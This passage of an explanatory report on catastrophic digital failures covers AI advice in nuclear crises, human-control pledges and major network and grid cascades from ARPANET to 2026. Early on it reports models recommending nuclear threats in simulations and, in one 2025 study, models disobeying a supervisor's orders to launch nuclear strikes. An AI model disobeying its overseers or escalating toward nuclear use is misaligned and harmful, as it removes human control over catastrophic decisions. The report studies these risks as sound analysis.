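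| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek once and got a recommendation to threaten nuclear force could not know that asking again might produce a milder one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Some of the variation comes from the study's design, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' output partly random and shuffled the options each time. They had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. When they reran some escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine several of the listed options or attach conditions to them.

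Longer simulations have given more alarming results. Jensen and colleagues summarise a study by Payne in which models led opposing states through a crisis over many turns. The norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, models reduced their violence but never made concessions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

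Payne's finding seems to conflict with the benchmark's very low rate of nuclear use. The difference may come from the task, because a model choosing once from a list has no opponent who responds and no earlier threats to carry out. A real crisis would have both, so a model's restraint on a single question is weak evidence of how it would behave after several rounds.

None of these studies tested a real command system, in which a model might have other instructions, classified data and a narrower job. The benchmark's results apply to the model versions it tested, and companies have since released newer ones. More importantly, the studies measure what a model recommends, while the aircraft experiments measure whether people follow a machine's advice. Nobody has published an experiment that gives experienced officers a model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis and records how often it changes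 their decisions.

### What the pledges cover

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, have not.

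By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader, legally non-binding declaration on military AI. It asks governments to train personnel to understand the limits of such systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers the steps between the decision and the launch. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

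Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" in a decision is weaker than requiring them to control it.

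None of these promises defines how much a person must do. The analyst who sent out the report on the Chinese ship was a human in the loop, and so was every officer who read it. A president who approved a launch after seven minutes, based on a summary written by software, would satisfy a promise of human control even if nobody had checked the summary. A leader who switched Perimeter to its automatic mode in a crisis could claim that a human had decided in advance to retaliate.

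To catch a computer error, a person would need evidence that did not come through the same computer, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to reject the computer's advice without breaking a rule. The pledges of human control leave these conditions out. The officers of 3 June 1980 had independent evidence and enough time to examine it, and they still raised the alert after everyone had stopped believing the warning.

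Countries also cannot easily check one another's promises that their command systems require a person's approval. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can detect whether a command system requires approval, and even if inspectors could read the software, its owner could change it after they left.

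### What a fail-safe review would check

A *fail-safe review* is a systematic search of a country's nuclear forces for ways an error could lead to a launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for 2022. Berghofer proposes that every nuclear-armed state hold them regularly. Past failures can help reviewers decide what to test.

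| Question for reviewers | Failure that prompts it |
|---|---|
| Can test data reach a live display? | NORAD, November 1979 and March 1980 |
| Can officers see sensor data that has not passed through the main computer? | NORAD, June 1980, when command posts could check only some sensors directly |
| Can an officer end an alert that nobody believes, or does the checklist carry it upwards? | The Pentagon's conference of 3 June 1980 |
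| If nobody intervenes, does the system stop or continue? | The Patriot batteries, 2003 |
| Do two apparently independent confirmations depend on the same program or source? | The merging of sensor data by software |
| Does a report written with AI show which facts came from where? | The Chinese ship, 2026 |

Reviewers could also test automation bias directly by adding false warnings to exercises without telling participants which were false. They could record how long officers took to reject each warning, what evidence they used, and which forces moved in the meantime. They could repeat the exercise with and without an AI adviser to find out whether the adviser helped. The exercises would have to be completely separate from the live network, since a test of this kind caused the alarm of November 1979.

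A government can carry out such a review without negotiating with anyone, which makes it easier to arrange than a treaty. But the government would probably keep the results secret, so its rivals would not know whether the faults had been repaired.

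## How a network failure spreads and where it stops

NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 probably came from one chip that changed a few bits in a message. That October, a similar hardware fault stopped an entire American computer network for hours. Large network failures leave better evidence than false alarms because companies often publish their own investigations and outsiders can measure the traffic. Engineers have stopped every large network failure so far, but some of their methods would not work on a larger one.

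### Faults that copy themselves

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, stopped working in October 1980. Each of its routers regularly sent out an update on the state of its lines, and any router that received a new update passed it on to all its neighbours. Each router numbered its own updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so that other routers could recognise old ones. Because the numbers repeated, a router treated one update as newer than another if its number was up to 32 higher, or more than 32 lower.

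On 27 October a faulty router dropped bits from one update's number. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, worked out that 44 (101100 in binary) had probably become 40 (101000) and then 8 (001000). By the rule, 44 was newer than 40 and 40 was newer than 8, but 8 was also newer than 44, because it was 36 lower. Each router therefore repeatedly accepted all three versions in turn and sent them to its neighbours. This left the routers too busy to exchange the routine messages that showed their lines were working, so they treated the lines as dead.

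Each update carried a check number to reveal damage in transit. But the bits were lost in a router's memory, and when the router resent the update, it built a new message from the damaged data, so the check missed the damage. NORAD's faulty chip exposed the same gap.

Engineers restarted some routers in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network and their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. The engineers ended the failure by instructing every router to ignore updates from the one where the trouble had begun. Distributing such an instruction normally took minutes, but it could take three or four hours on the crippled network. They also decided to change the rule so that a number exactly 32 higher would no longer count as newer. This breaks the circle, since 40 is exactly 32 more than 8, but Rosen warned that it could not rule out related problems.

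In January 1990 a recovery procedure spread a fault through the American long-distance telephone network. On the afternoon of the 15th, an AT&T switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. According to AT&T's technical account, the switch followed its routine recovery procedure. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds and automatically signalled the switches connected to it to send no new calls in the meantime. But when the New York switch started sending calls again, its messages could arrive so close together that they triggered a bug in the receiving switch. That switch then reset itself too, and when it recovered, its messages triggered the same bug in other switches.

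AT&T had loaded the faulty program into all 114 of its switches in mid-December, according to the company's Larry Seese in a trade-press report reproduced in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). The bug was a single misplaced line of code that rigorous testing had missed, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a study of the collapse. Because all the switches had the same bug, having many of them gave little protection.

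*A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half of all long-distance calls failed for much of that afternoon and night. Engineers stabilised the network after nine hours by cutting the number of messages between switches, which gave each switch time to finish recovering. By then, more than 50 million calls had failed. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* notes that the harm would have been worse on a working day, but banks and government offices were closed for a public holiday.

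Buying service from several telephone companies would not necessarily have helped either. The local networks that failed in California and Pennsylvania the following year all used signalling software from one supplier, according to Time's *communications disconnected part 2*.

### A control room without alarms

Grid operators need to know within minutes when a power line fails, because one failure can set off others. On 14 August 2003 the operators at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, did not know that lines were failing because their alarm software had stopped at 2.14 p.m. without displaying any sign of trouble. The best account of what followed is the 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up to investigate.

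The software had a *race condition*, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at the same moment. The alarm program got stuck in a loop, and unprocessed alarms piled up. The main server failed at 2.41. The backup took over with the same stalled program and unprocessed alarms, and it failed 13 minutes later.

Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators gave the calls too little weight because their own screens looked normal. This was the other form of automation bias, an error of omission. The Task Force thought cutting off power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron during that hour could have prevented the wider blackout.

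Just before 4.06 a fourth major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight American states and Ontario. Some 50 million people lost power. Relays, the automatic switches that disconnect a line or generator before it is damaged, spread the failure because each line they disconnected pushed its current on to other lines. They also stopped it by separating the failing area from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of the equipment was ready to use again because the relays had protected it. But some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

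### One update installed everywhere

The failure of 19 July 2024 came from a small data file that CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent to computers running its software. It did not spread from machine to machine. The file used 21 pieces of input, but the program on the computers supplied only 20, and when the program tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. Because the program loaded whenever a computer started, many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

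CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Some organisations kept the keys to their encrypted disks on servers that had also crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Most machines were working again within about ten days.

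The networks between the machines kept working. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the company Benocs, writing for the Internet Society, examined traffic at four European internet providers and an exchange point. Traffic fell noticeably at only one provider, by about 8.5 per cent. The working networks helped the recovery because staff could still look up instructions and share solutions. Internet traffic can therefore look normal during a serious failure in the services that use it.

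Repairing machines by hand is slow. If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand working years. This was feasible because thousands of organisations did the work at the same time. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of Windows machines were affected, so a similar fault in Windows itself could require over a hundred times as much work.

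### Automation that defeated its own safeguards

The Amazon cloud failure of 19–20 October 2025 began in a system meant to keep a database reachable. Programs find the database by looking up its address in a directory. According to Amazon, one program planned what the directory should contain, and three identical programs could each carry out those plans, for redundancy.

That night one of the three programs was running very slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, another applied a much newer one and began to delete outdated plans. The slow program then replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on an earlier check that was no longer valid to confirm that its plan was the latest. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the directory with no address for the database in Amazon's northern Virginia region. This also prevented all three programs from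 correcting the directory.

Engineers restored the address by hand in about two and a half hours, but other systems had failed in the meantime. One of them, which manages the physical servers that customers rent, had lost contact with many of those servers. It tried to restore so many connections at once that requests expired and went back into the queue before it could finish them. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. The whole failure lasted more than 14 hours. Amazon switched off the automatic directory programs worldwide until it could correct them.

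A clean-up program caused another outage in February 2026, at the internet company Cloudflare. The program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it, and the outage lasted six hours.

### Failover that overloaded healthy servers

*Failover* means moving work automatically from a failed machine to a working one. On 12 November 2026, it helped disable Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

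The servers in front of Exchange Online had contained a bug since July. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), it made processes queue for exclusive access to the same data. Microsoft had missed the bug because it tested on less powerful servers, where fewer processes competed. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from the video-meeting service Teams moved to the same servers. Planned maintenance had also taken nearly 14 per cent of the capacity out of service, so each remaining server had about 16 per cent more work. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its final incident report that without the bug, these conditions would not have caused a disruption, even at the busiest time of day in North America.

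The first servers stopped responding at about 12.35 p.m. Washington time. Failover sent their traffic to other servers, which made the same bug more likely to appear there. If four-fifths of a group of servers stop and all their traffic moves, each remaining server receives five times its normal share, and more than 80 per cent of Microsoft's servers stopped. The company had divided its network into partitions to keep failures regional, but they did not contain this one. Within 14 minutes, traffic had more than halved at 16 of the 32 locations that eventually went offline, and after an hour total Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent.

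Email programs and phones kept retrying, so connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal while responses fell to 73 per cent below. Whenever a server came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, researchers call this a *metastable failure*, which continues after its original cause has gone, so repairing the bug was not enough to end the outage.

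Microsoft isolated some of the servers, restarted them and let traffic back to see whether they stayed up, according to a status message quoted in Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026). It then repaired large groups at a time, often more than half of a region, so that more servers could share the waiting traffic. Infoblox saw traffic recover after almost 18 hours. Microsoft's official times, summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, put the outage at nearly 24 hours, probably because they include partial problems before and after the collapse.

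The outage disrupted work in more than 70 countries, including at courts, hospitals and pharmacies (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). At a German theme park hotel, chlorine injured 15 guests after the outage blocked the warnings, according to Okunytė (2026) in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*. But the outage did not affect organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines, and Teams and several other services moved to a different set of servers.

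GitHub, which hosts software projects, had an outage similar to Microsoft's on 5 October 2026, according to the website Network Incidents. After a partial network fault, GitHub's jobs moved to a healthy region, which also began to fail. Adding capacity helped to end the outage, which lasted less than four hours.

### Whether the outages of November 2026 were connected

The day after the Microsoft outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. At about 3.30 p.m. the network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control planes between airports. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had overwhelmed ageing equipment. The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site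 in Arkansas. The network recovered after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both sites, much as the ARPANET's engineers had set their routers to ignore one of the others.

The companies involved dispute the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by moving a circuit from copper wire to optical fibre. The manufacturer of the routers where the flood began says its device worked as the installer had configured it. According to the FAA, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the halt. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution. The halt also loosened a tightly coupled system, because planes waiting at an airport do not need a controller's constant attention.

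Within days JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and a classified network at the National Security Agency also had failures. Many people suspected a single cause, such as an attack by AI agents. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the outages happened because companies were repairing security flaws on a much larger scale than before. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Deutscher (2026) adds that AI models had found thousands of such flaws in recent months, which left less time to prepare each repair.

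This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the two largest outages well. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and its effects appeared when traffic moved during planned maintenance. The FAA's trouble involved new routers and a long-planned replacement of copper wire. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer quoted by Walker (2026) in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, said the incidents had very little in common and resembled the cascading failures of past decades.

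Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. Walker reports that the outage tracker Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports from the United States in a week, the most in a year, but had recorded only three major outages in 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages happened independently at that typical rate, about one week in nine would have three or more.

### Two networks that depend on each other

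In all these cases something limited the spread. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) examines what happens when two networks depend on each other completely, such as a power grid that needs a communications network for control and a communications network that needs the grid for electricity.

In their model, each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some power stations disables their partners, which breaks the communications network into pieces. Nodes in the smaller pieces stop working and disable their partners in the grid, so the grid breaks up further.

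Suppose a share *p* of nodes survives the initial damage, and each node originally had *k* links on average, placed at random. In a very large network, the share *P* of the original nodes that still work at the end is given by:

- one network alone: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))
- two dependent networks: *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the working cluster. With two networks, this term is squared because a node and its partner both need such a link. The table shows the results for four links per node.

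| Nodes lost at the start | Nodes still working, one network | Nodes still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

A single network shrinks gradually and has no large working cluster left after losing 75 per cent of its nodes. The dependent networks collapse after losing about 39 per cent, and at that point nearly a third of their nodes stop working.

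The cascade explains why this is so sudden. When the damaged network loses 40 per cent of its nodes, 53 per cent of the original nodes are still in its largest cluster. As the damage passes back and forth, that share falls to 43, 39, 36 and 34 per cent. The losses shrink for a while, then grow again until nothing is left. After a loss of 38 per cent, the cascade dies out, but its early rounds are so similar that an observer could hardly tell which outcome would follow.

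Real networks rarely depend on each other so completely. Telephone exchanges have batteries and generators, and many power stations can run for some time without instructions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) showed in *Interdependent Networks* that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

Electricity also does not behave as the model assumes. A power station outside the largest cluster can keep its own town supplied, so the model sometimes exaggerates the damage. It can also understate the damage, because when a few lines fail, their current shifts to other lines and can overload them. The blackout of 2003 began this way, with the loss of a tiny fraction of the grid. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) found in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?*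 that models based only on connections could be misleading.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) simulated the flow of power as well as the connections. They found that linking a grid to a communications network could make large blackouts less likely, because operators could use the information to respond. FirstEnergy's operators did not have that information, even though they had the link. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues shows that dependence can turn a gradual failure into an abrupt one, but it is not a reason to expect a real grid to survive losing 38 per cent of its nodes and collapse at 40 per cent.

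### The same locks everywhere

Companies that buy different computers and programs may still depend on the same few cryptographic methods, which protect payments, passwords and private messages across the internet. These methods also provide *digital signatures*, which let a computer check that a software update came from the manufacturer. A weakness in a widely used method would be a common-mode failure that companies could not avoid by choosing different suppliers.

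*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought their own move to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

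Outsiders cannot fully check the assurance without knowing which algorithms are weak, but it has some support. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, considered the discovery valid and relevant to algorithms now in use but saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

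A mathematical weakness stops machines only if somebody exploits it, and keeping the method secret gives defenders time. But if attackers could forge signatures, they could send out a harmful update that computers would accept as genuine. The result might resemble the CrowdStrike failure, except that nobody would withdraw the file after 78 minutes. The usual remedy of sending out a repair would also be unreliable, because computers could not distinguish a genuine update from a forged one.

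In a smaller case in 2017, researchers found that chips in hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards generated weak keys. The government suspended the affected certificates and let people renew many of them online, using a different method. It knew which cards were affected and could reach their owners. Replacing weak cryptography worldwide will take much longer, because many old machines are hard to update. As with the year 2000 problem, the warning came before any known harm, but this danger has no fixed date.

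### Whether the same brakes would hold in a larger failure

| Failure | What stopped it | What this required |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Routers ignored the faulty one | Some working path to every router |
| AT&T, 1990 | Engineers reduced the messages between switches | Control of the switches during the failure |
| Blackout, 2003 | Relays separated the failing area | Stable grids around it |
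| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staff deleted the file by hand | Enough people who could reach the machines |
| Amazon, 2025 | Engineers took over from the automation and limited the work | A correct address list and people who understood the system |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Staff restarted large groups of servers | A working network and enough healthy servers to absorb the queue |
| FAA, 2026 | The contractor blocked two sites | Finding where the flood began |

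Blocking the source should work in a network of almost any size if engineers can find the source and still reach the other machines. Blocking it would not have helped against CrowdStrike's update or AT&T's bug, because the flaw was already on every machine. Relays also work in a very large grid, since each one responds to local conditions without central command. But they protect equipment rather than customers, and the larger the blackout, the fewer neighbouring grids still have power to help with the restart.

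Limiting demand also works at a large scale and takes little labour. Programs can wait longer between attempts to reconnect, and a service can admit a few users at a time. Operators may hesitate to limit demand, however, because they have to leave some people without service so that others can have it. FirstEnergy's operators needed to cut off some customers before 4.06 p.m. but did not know that they had to.

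Of these remedies, repair by hand is the most likely to fail, because the number of skilled people does not grow with the number of broken machines. All of them are weaker when the people making repairs depend on the system that has failed. The ARPANET's engineers could still use telephones, and Microsoft's network remained reachable throughout its outage. But in October 2021, a routing mistake cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. Its engineers also lost their remote tools, so they had to go to the buildings and get past the security there. The outage lasted about six hours. In Canada, a failure at the telephone company Rogers in July 2022 cut off many of its own staff, who relied on its network to communicate.

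Mahmoud Elkhodr, an Australian academic, argues in *Microsoft has suffered a global outage* (2026) that the whole internet is unlikely to fail, but services that share systems can fail together. The record supports both claims, as well as Manheim's view that engineers plan for expected faults and can miss an unusual combination of them. In 1990, 2003 and 2025, programs or backups meant to keep a system running shared the fault, spread it or caused it.

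But none of these failures came close to a global catastrophe. The longest lasted a week or two, and in every case nearly all the equipment survived. A software failure could last for months only if it kept coming back after repairs, cut off the people making the repairs, or damaged machines that factories are slow to replace. Haranas describes a partial example of such damage. In March 2026, drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon's customers moved their work to data centres elsewhere, which was possible only because the damage was regional.

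## Whether losing digital systems could threaten human survival

Computer failures kill people mainly by cutting off electricity, water, food or medical care for longer than stocks and backup power last. Whether a very long failure could cause mass deaths depends on how fast each reserve runs out and whether people can find a substitute.

### From an outage to mass death

The figures below are rough and mostly American. The figure for farm diesel is for the whole world.

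| Need | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| Card payments | No time at all without power, after which people need cash or credit |
| Mobile phone masts | A few hours on batteries, longer with a generator |
| Unrefrigerated meat, fish and dairy | About two hours |
| Running water | About a day from a full water tower |
| Food in a city | About three days |
| Hospital electricity | Up to four days, if the hospital has enough fuel |
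| Insulin | About four weeks at room temperature |
| Diesel for farming | About a year, if nobody else uses it |

Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014) reports that Americans refrigerate 70 per cent of their food at some point between farm and table. It gives a two-hour limit for unrefrigerated food, but that limit applies only once the food is warm, and a closed refrigerator stays cold for about four hours. American hospitals are expected to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they do not have to store enough fuel to last that long.

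Most of these limits depend on fuel. Hospitals, waterworks and phone masts need diesel for their generators, and lorries need it to deliver food and diesel. Most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity, so a town could run short of fuel while the stations' underground tanks were full.

Some systems are easier to replace than others. In 1970 a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months, and people kept trading with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. People can boil river water if they have fuel. Warehouse staff who lose their ordering software can send every shop a standard load.

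Some people would die quickly in an outage even if their neighbours helped them. A patient on a home ventilator may have only hours of battery power, and most people with kidney failure die within a week or two without dialysis. But an outage would kill a large share of the population only if it deprived healthy people of water and food for weeks and governments failed to bring in either.

Puerto Rico has come closer than most places to a long, widespread loss of power. After Hurricane Maria in September 2017, some residents waited about 11 months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first six months, or about 0.09 per cent of the population. That figure includes deaths from the storm itself. However, ships and aircraft brought fuel, food and generators from the mainland. Those supplies would not arrive if the mainland had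 no power either.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

The electricity supply depends on repair crews, who need telephones, fuel and working control systems, all of which eventually need electricity. Grid operators face a version of this problem after every total blackout, because most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and controls before they can generate their own.

Grid operators restore power after a blackout with *black-start* plants, which can start without electricity from the grid. Many are hydroelectric, since a battery or small generator can open the gates and let falling water turn the turbines. Each plant first supplies a small area, called an island. Operators add customers and other power stations a few at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance, and then connect the islands.

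Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a blackout on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. Voltage rose too fast, generators disconnected, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The cause was not a computer failure. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a timeline of the restart, given here in Spanish time.

| Time | Step |
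|---|---|
| 12.33 p.m. | Both grids collapse |
| 12.44 p.m. | Power returns to a first line from France |
| 1.04 p.m. | Power returns to the link with Morocco |
| By about 1.30 p.m. | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin a black start |
| 4.11 and 5.26 p.m. | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 6.36 p.m. | Power returns to a first line between Spain and Portugal |
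| 12.22 a.m. | Operators finish restoring Portugal's transmission grid |
| About 4 a.m. | Operators finish restoring Spain's |

By 3.30 p.m. Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to start others failed in at least six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final investigation, says parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours. Solar panels and other small generators that operators could not control had made the islands unstable. Telephone systems had also failed at power stations and local distribution companies, although the national grid operators' own systems kept working.

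The investigators recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. They also recommended realistic black-start tests every three years. The Iberian operators had help from France and Morocco, and little of their equipment was damaged and needed replacing. In a blackout across all of Europe, they would have had to rely on black-start plants, several of which did not start at the first attempt.

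A made-up example shows when the dependence between crews and power would prevent recovery. Suppose crews can double the working share of a network every two days. If 10 per cent works at the start, they reach 80 per cent in six days. If only 1 per cent works, they need about 13 days, so even very severe damage only delays recovery. But if half of the working sites also run out of fuel every two days, the losses cancel the repairs and the network never recovers. Backup power that lasts longer than the first repairs is therefore very valuable.

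### Deaths in the Iberian blackout

Officials reported eight deaths linked to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half resulted from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires after people improvised heat, light or power. Researchers looked for less obvious deaths by comparing total deaths with the number expected without a blackout.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 147 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with an uncertainty range from 35 fewer to 330 more. Similar rises had occurred at other times without a blackout. The blackout also interrupted the reporting of deaths for a few days.

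*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model that also accounted for temperature and public holidays. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the full week, there was no clear increase in Spain either. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The two Spanish estimates are close, but they are not independent because they count largely the same deaths.

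If Spain had continued to lose 167 people for every ten hours without power, about 146,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of the population, would have died in a year. This figure is unsuitable as a forecast because the death rate would rise as supplies ran out. But the calculation shows that estimates of mass death depend almost entirely on what happens after the first few days, and the Iberian blackout provides no evidence about that.

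### Farming without industry

Several researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, have estimated how a much longer failure would affect food. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) considered how a worldwide loss of electricity that stopped most industry would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

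One study started with maps of crop yields around 2010 and of the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers used in each place. A statistical model estimated how yields varied with these inputs, allowing for climate and soil. The study then simulated reducing the inputs in two phases.

In the first year, farmers have no electric irrigation pumps and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but they can still run their tractors. The world's above-ground diesel stocks total about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. From the second year, farmers have no tractors, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and use cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

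| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Africa loses the least, about 26 per cent on average over both phases, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs. North America and Oceania eventually lose almost 48 per cent, and some places might lose 75 per cent.

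Such losses would not necessarily starve half the world. Of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people now eat about 55 directly, while about 36 feed animals and the rest become fuel or other products. If harvests fell by 45 per cent, the remaining crops would supply as many calories as people now eat directly, but people would lose most of their meat, milk and eggs. Governments would have to slaughter most livestock and move grain to the people who needed it, without the usual fuel and communications.

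The real losses could be worse than the model predicts, because it compares modern farms with farms whose owners are used to working without machines. A farmer in Iowa who lost a tractor would have no trained oxen and might not know how to use them. The model also leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of suitable data, which Moersdorf and colleagues think makes their estimate of the losses too low. In one odd result, rice yields rose by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, so the figures for single crops deserve some caution.

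Trade would spread the shortage. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that such a loss of infrastructure would cut most countries' food imports by 25 to 50 per cent. Countries that farm with few machines but import much of their grain could therefore still go hungry.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled how food gets from farm to plate, linking the American power grid to fuel, the internet, transport and workers. If engineers restored the grid within weeks or months of a severe cyberattack, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared the food fairly. A year-long outage caused by an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, could lead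 to famine. The researchers checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, which were much shorter than a year.

Other ALLFED work is more optimistic. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that farming methods which need no industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, health care and transport in the short and medium term. These papers estimate what people could do if they organised themselves well, which is useful for planning but does not show that frightened governments with few working telephones would manage it.

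### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

Warnings about the power grid often include the claim that up to 90 per cent of Americans could die within a year of losing it. The figure appears in a July 2008 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a nuclear explosion high over Nebraska shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90 per cent of the population is dead after a year.

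Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat from such attacks, answered that it was "in the correct range". He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, but reasoned that about 30 million, or 10 per cent, could probably survive in a basically rural economy like that of the past.

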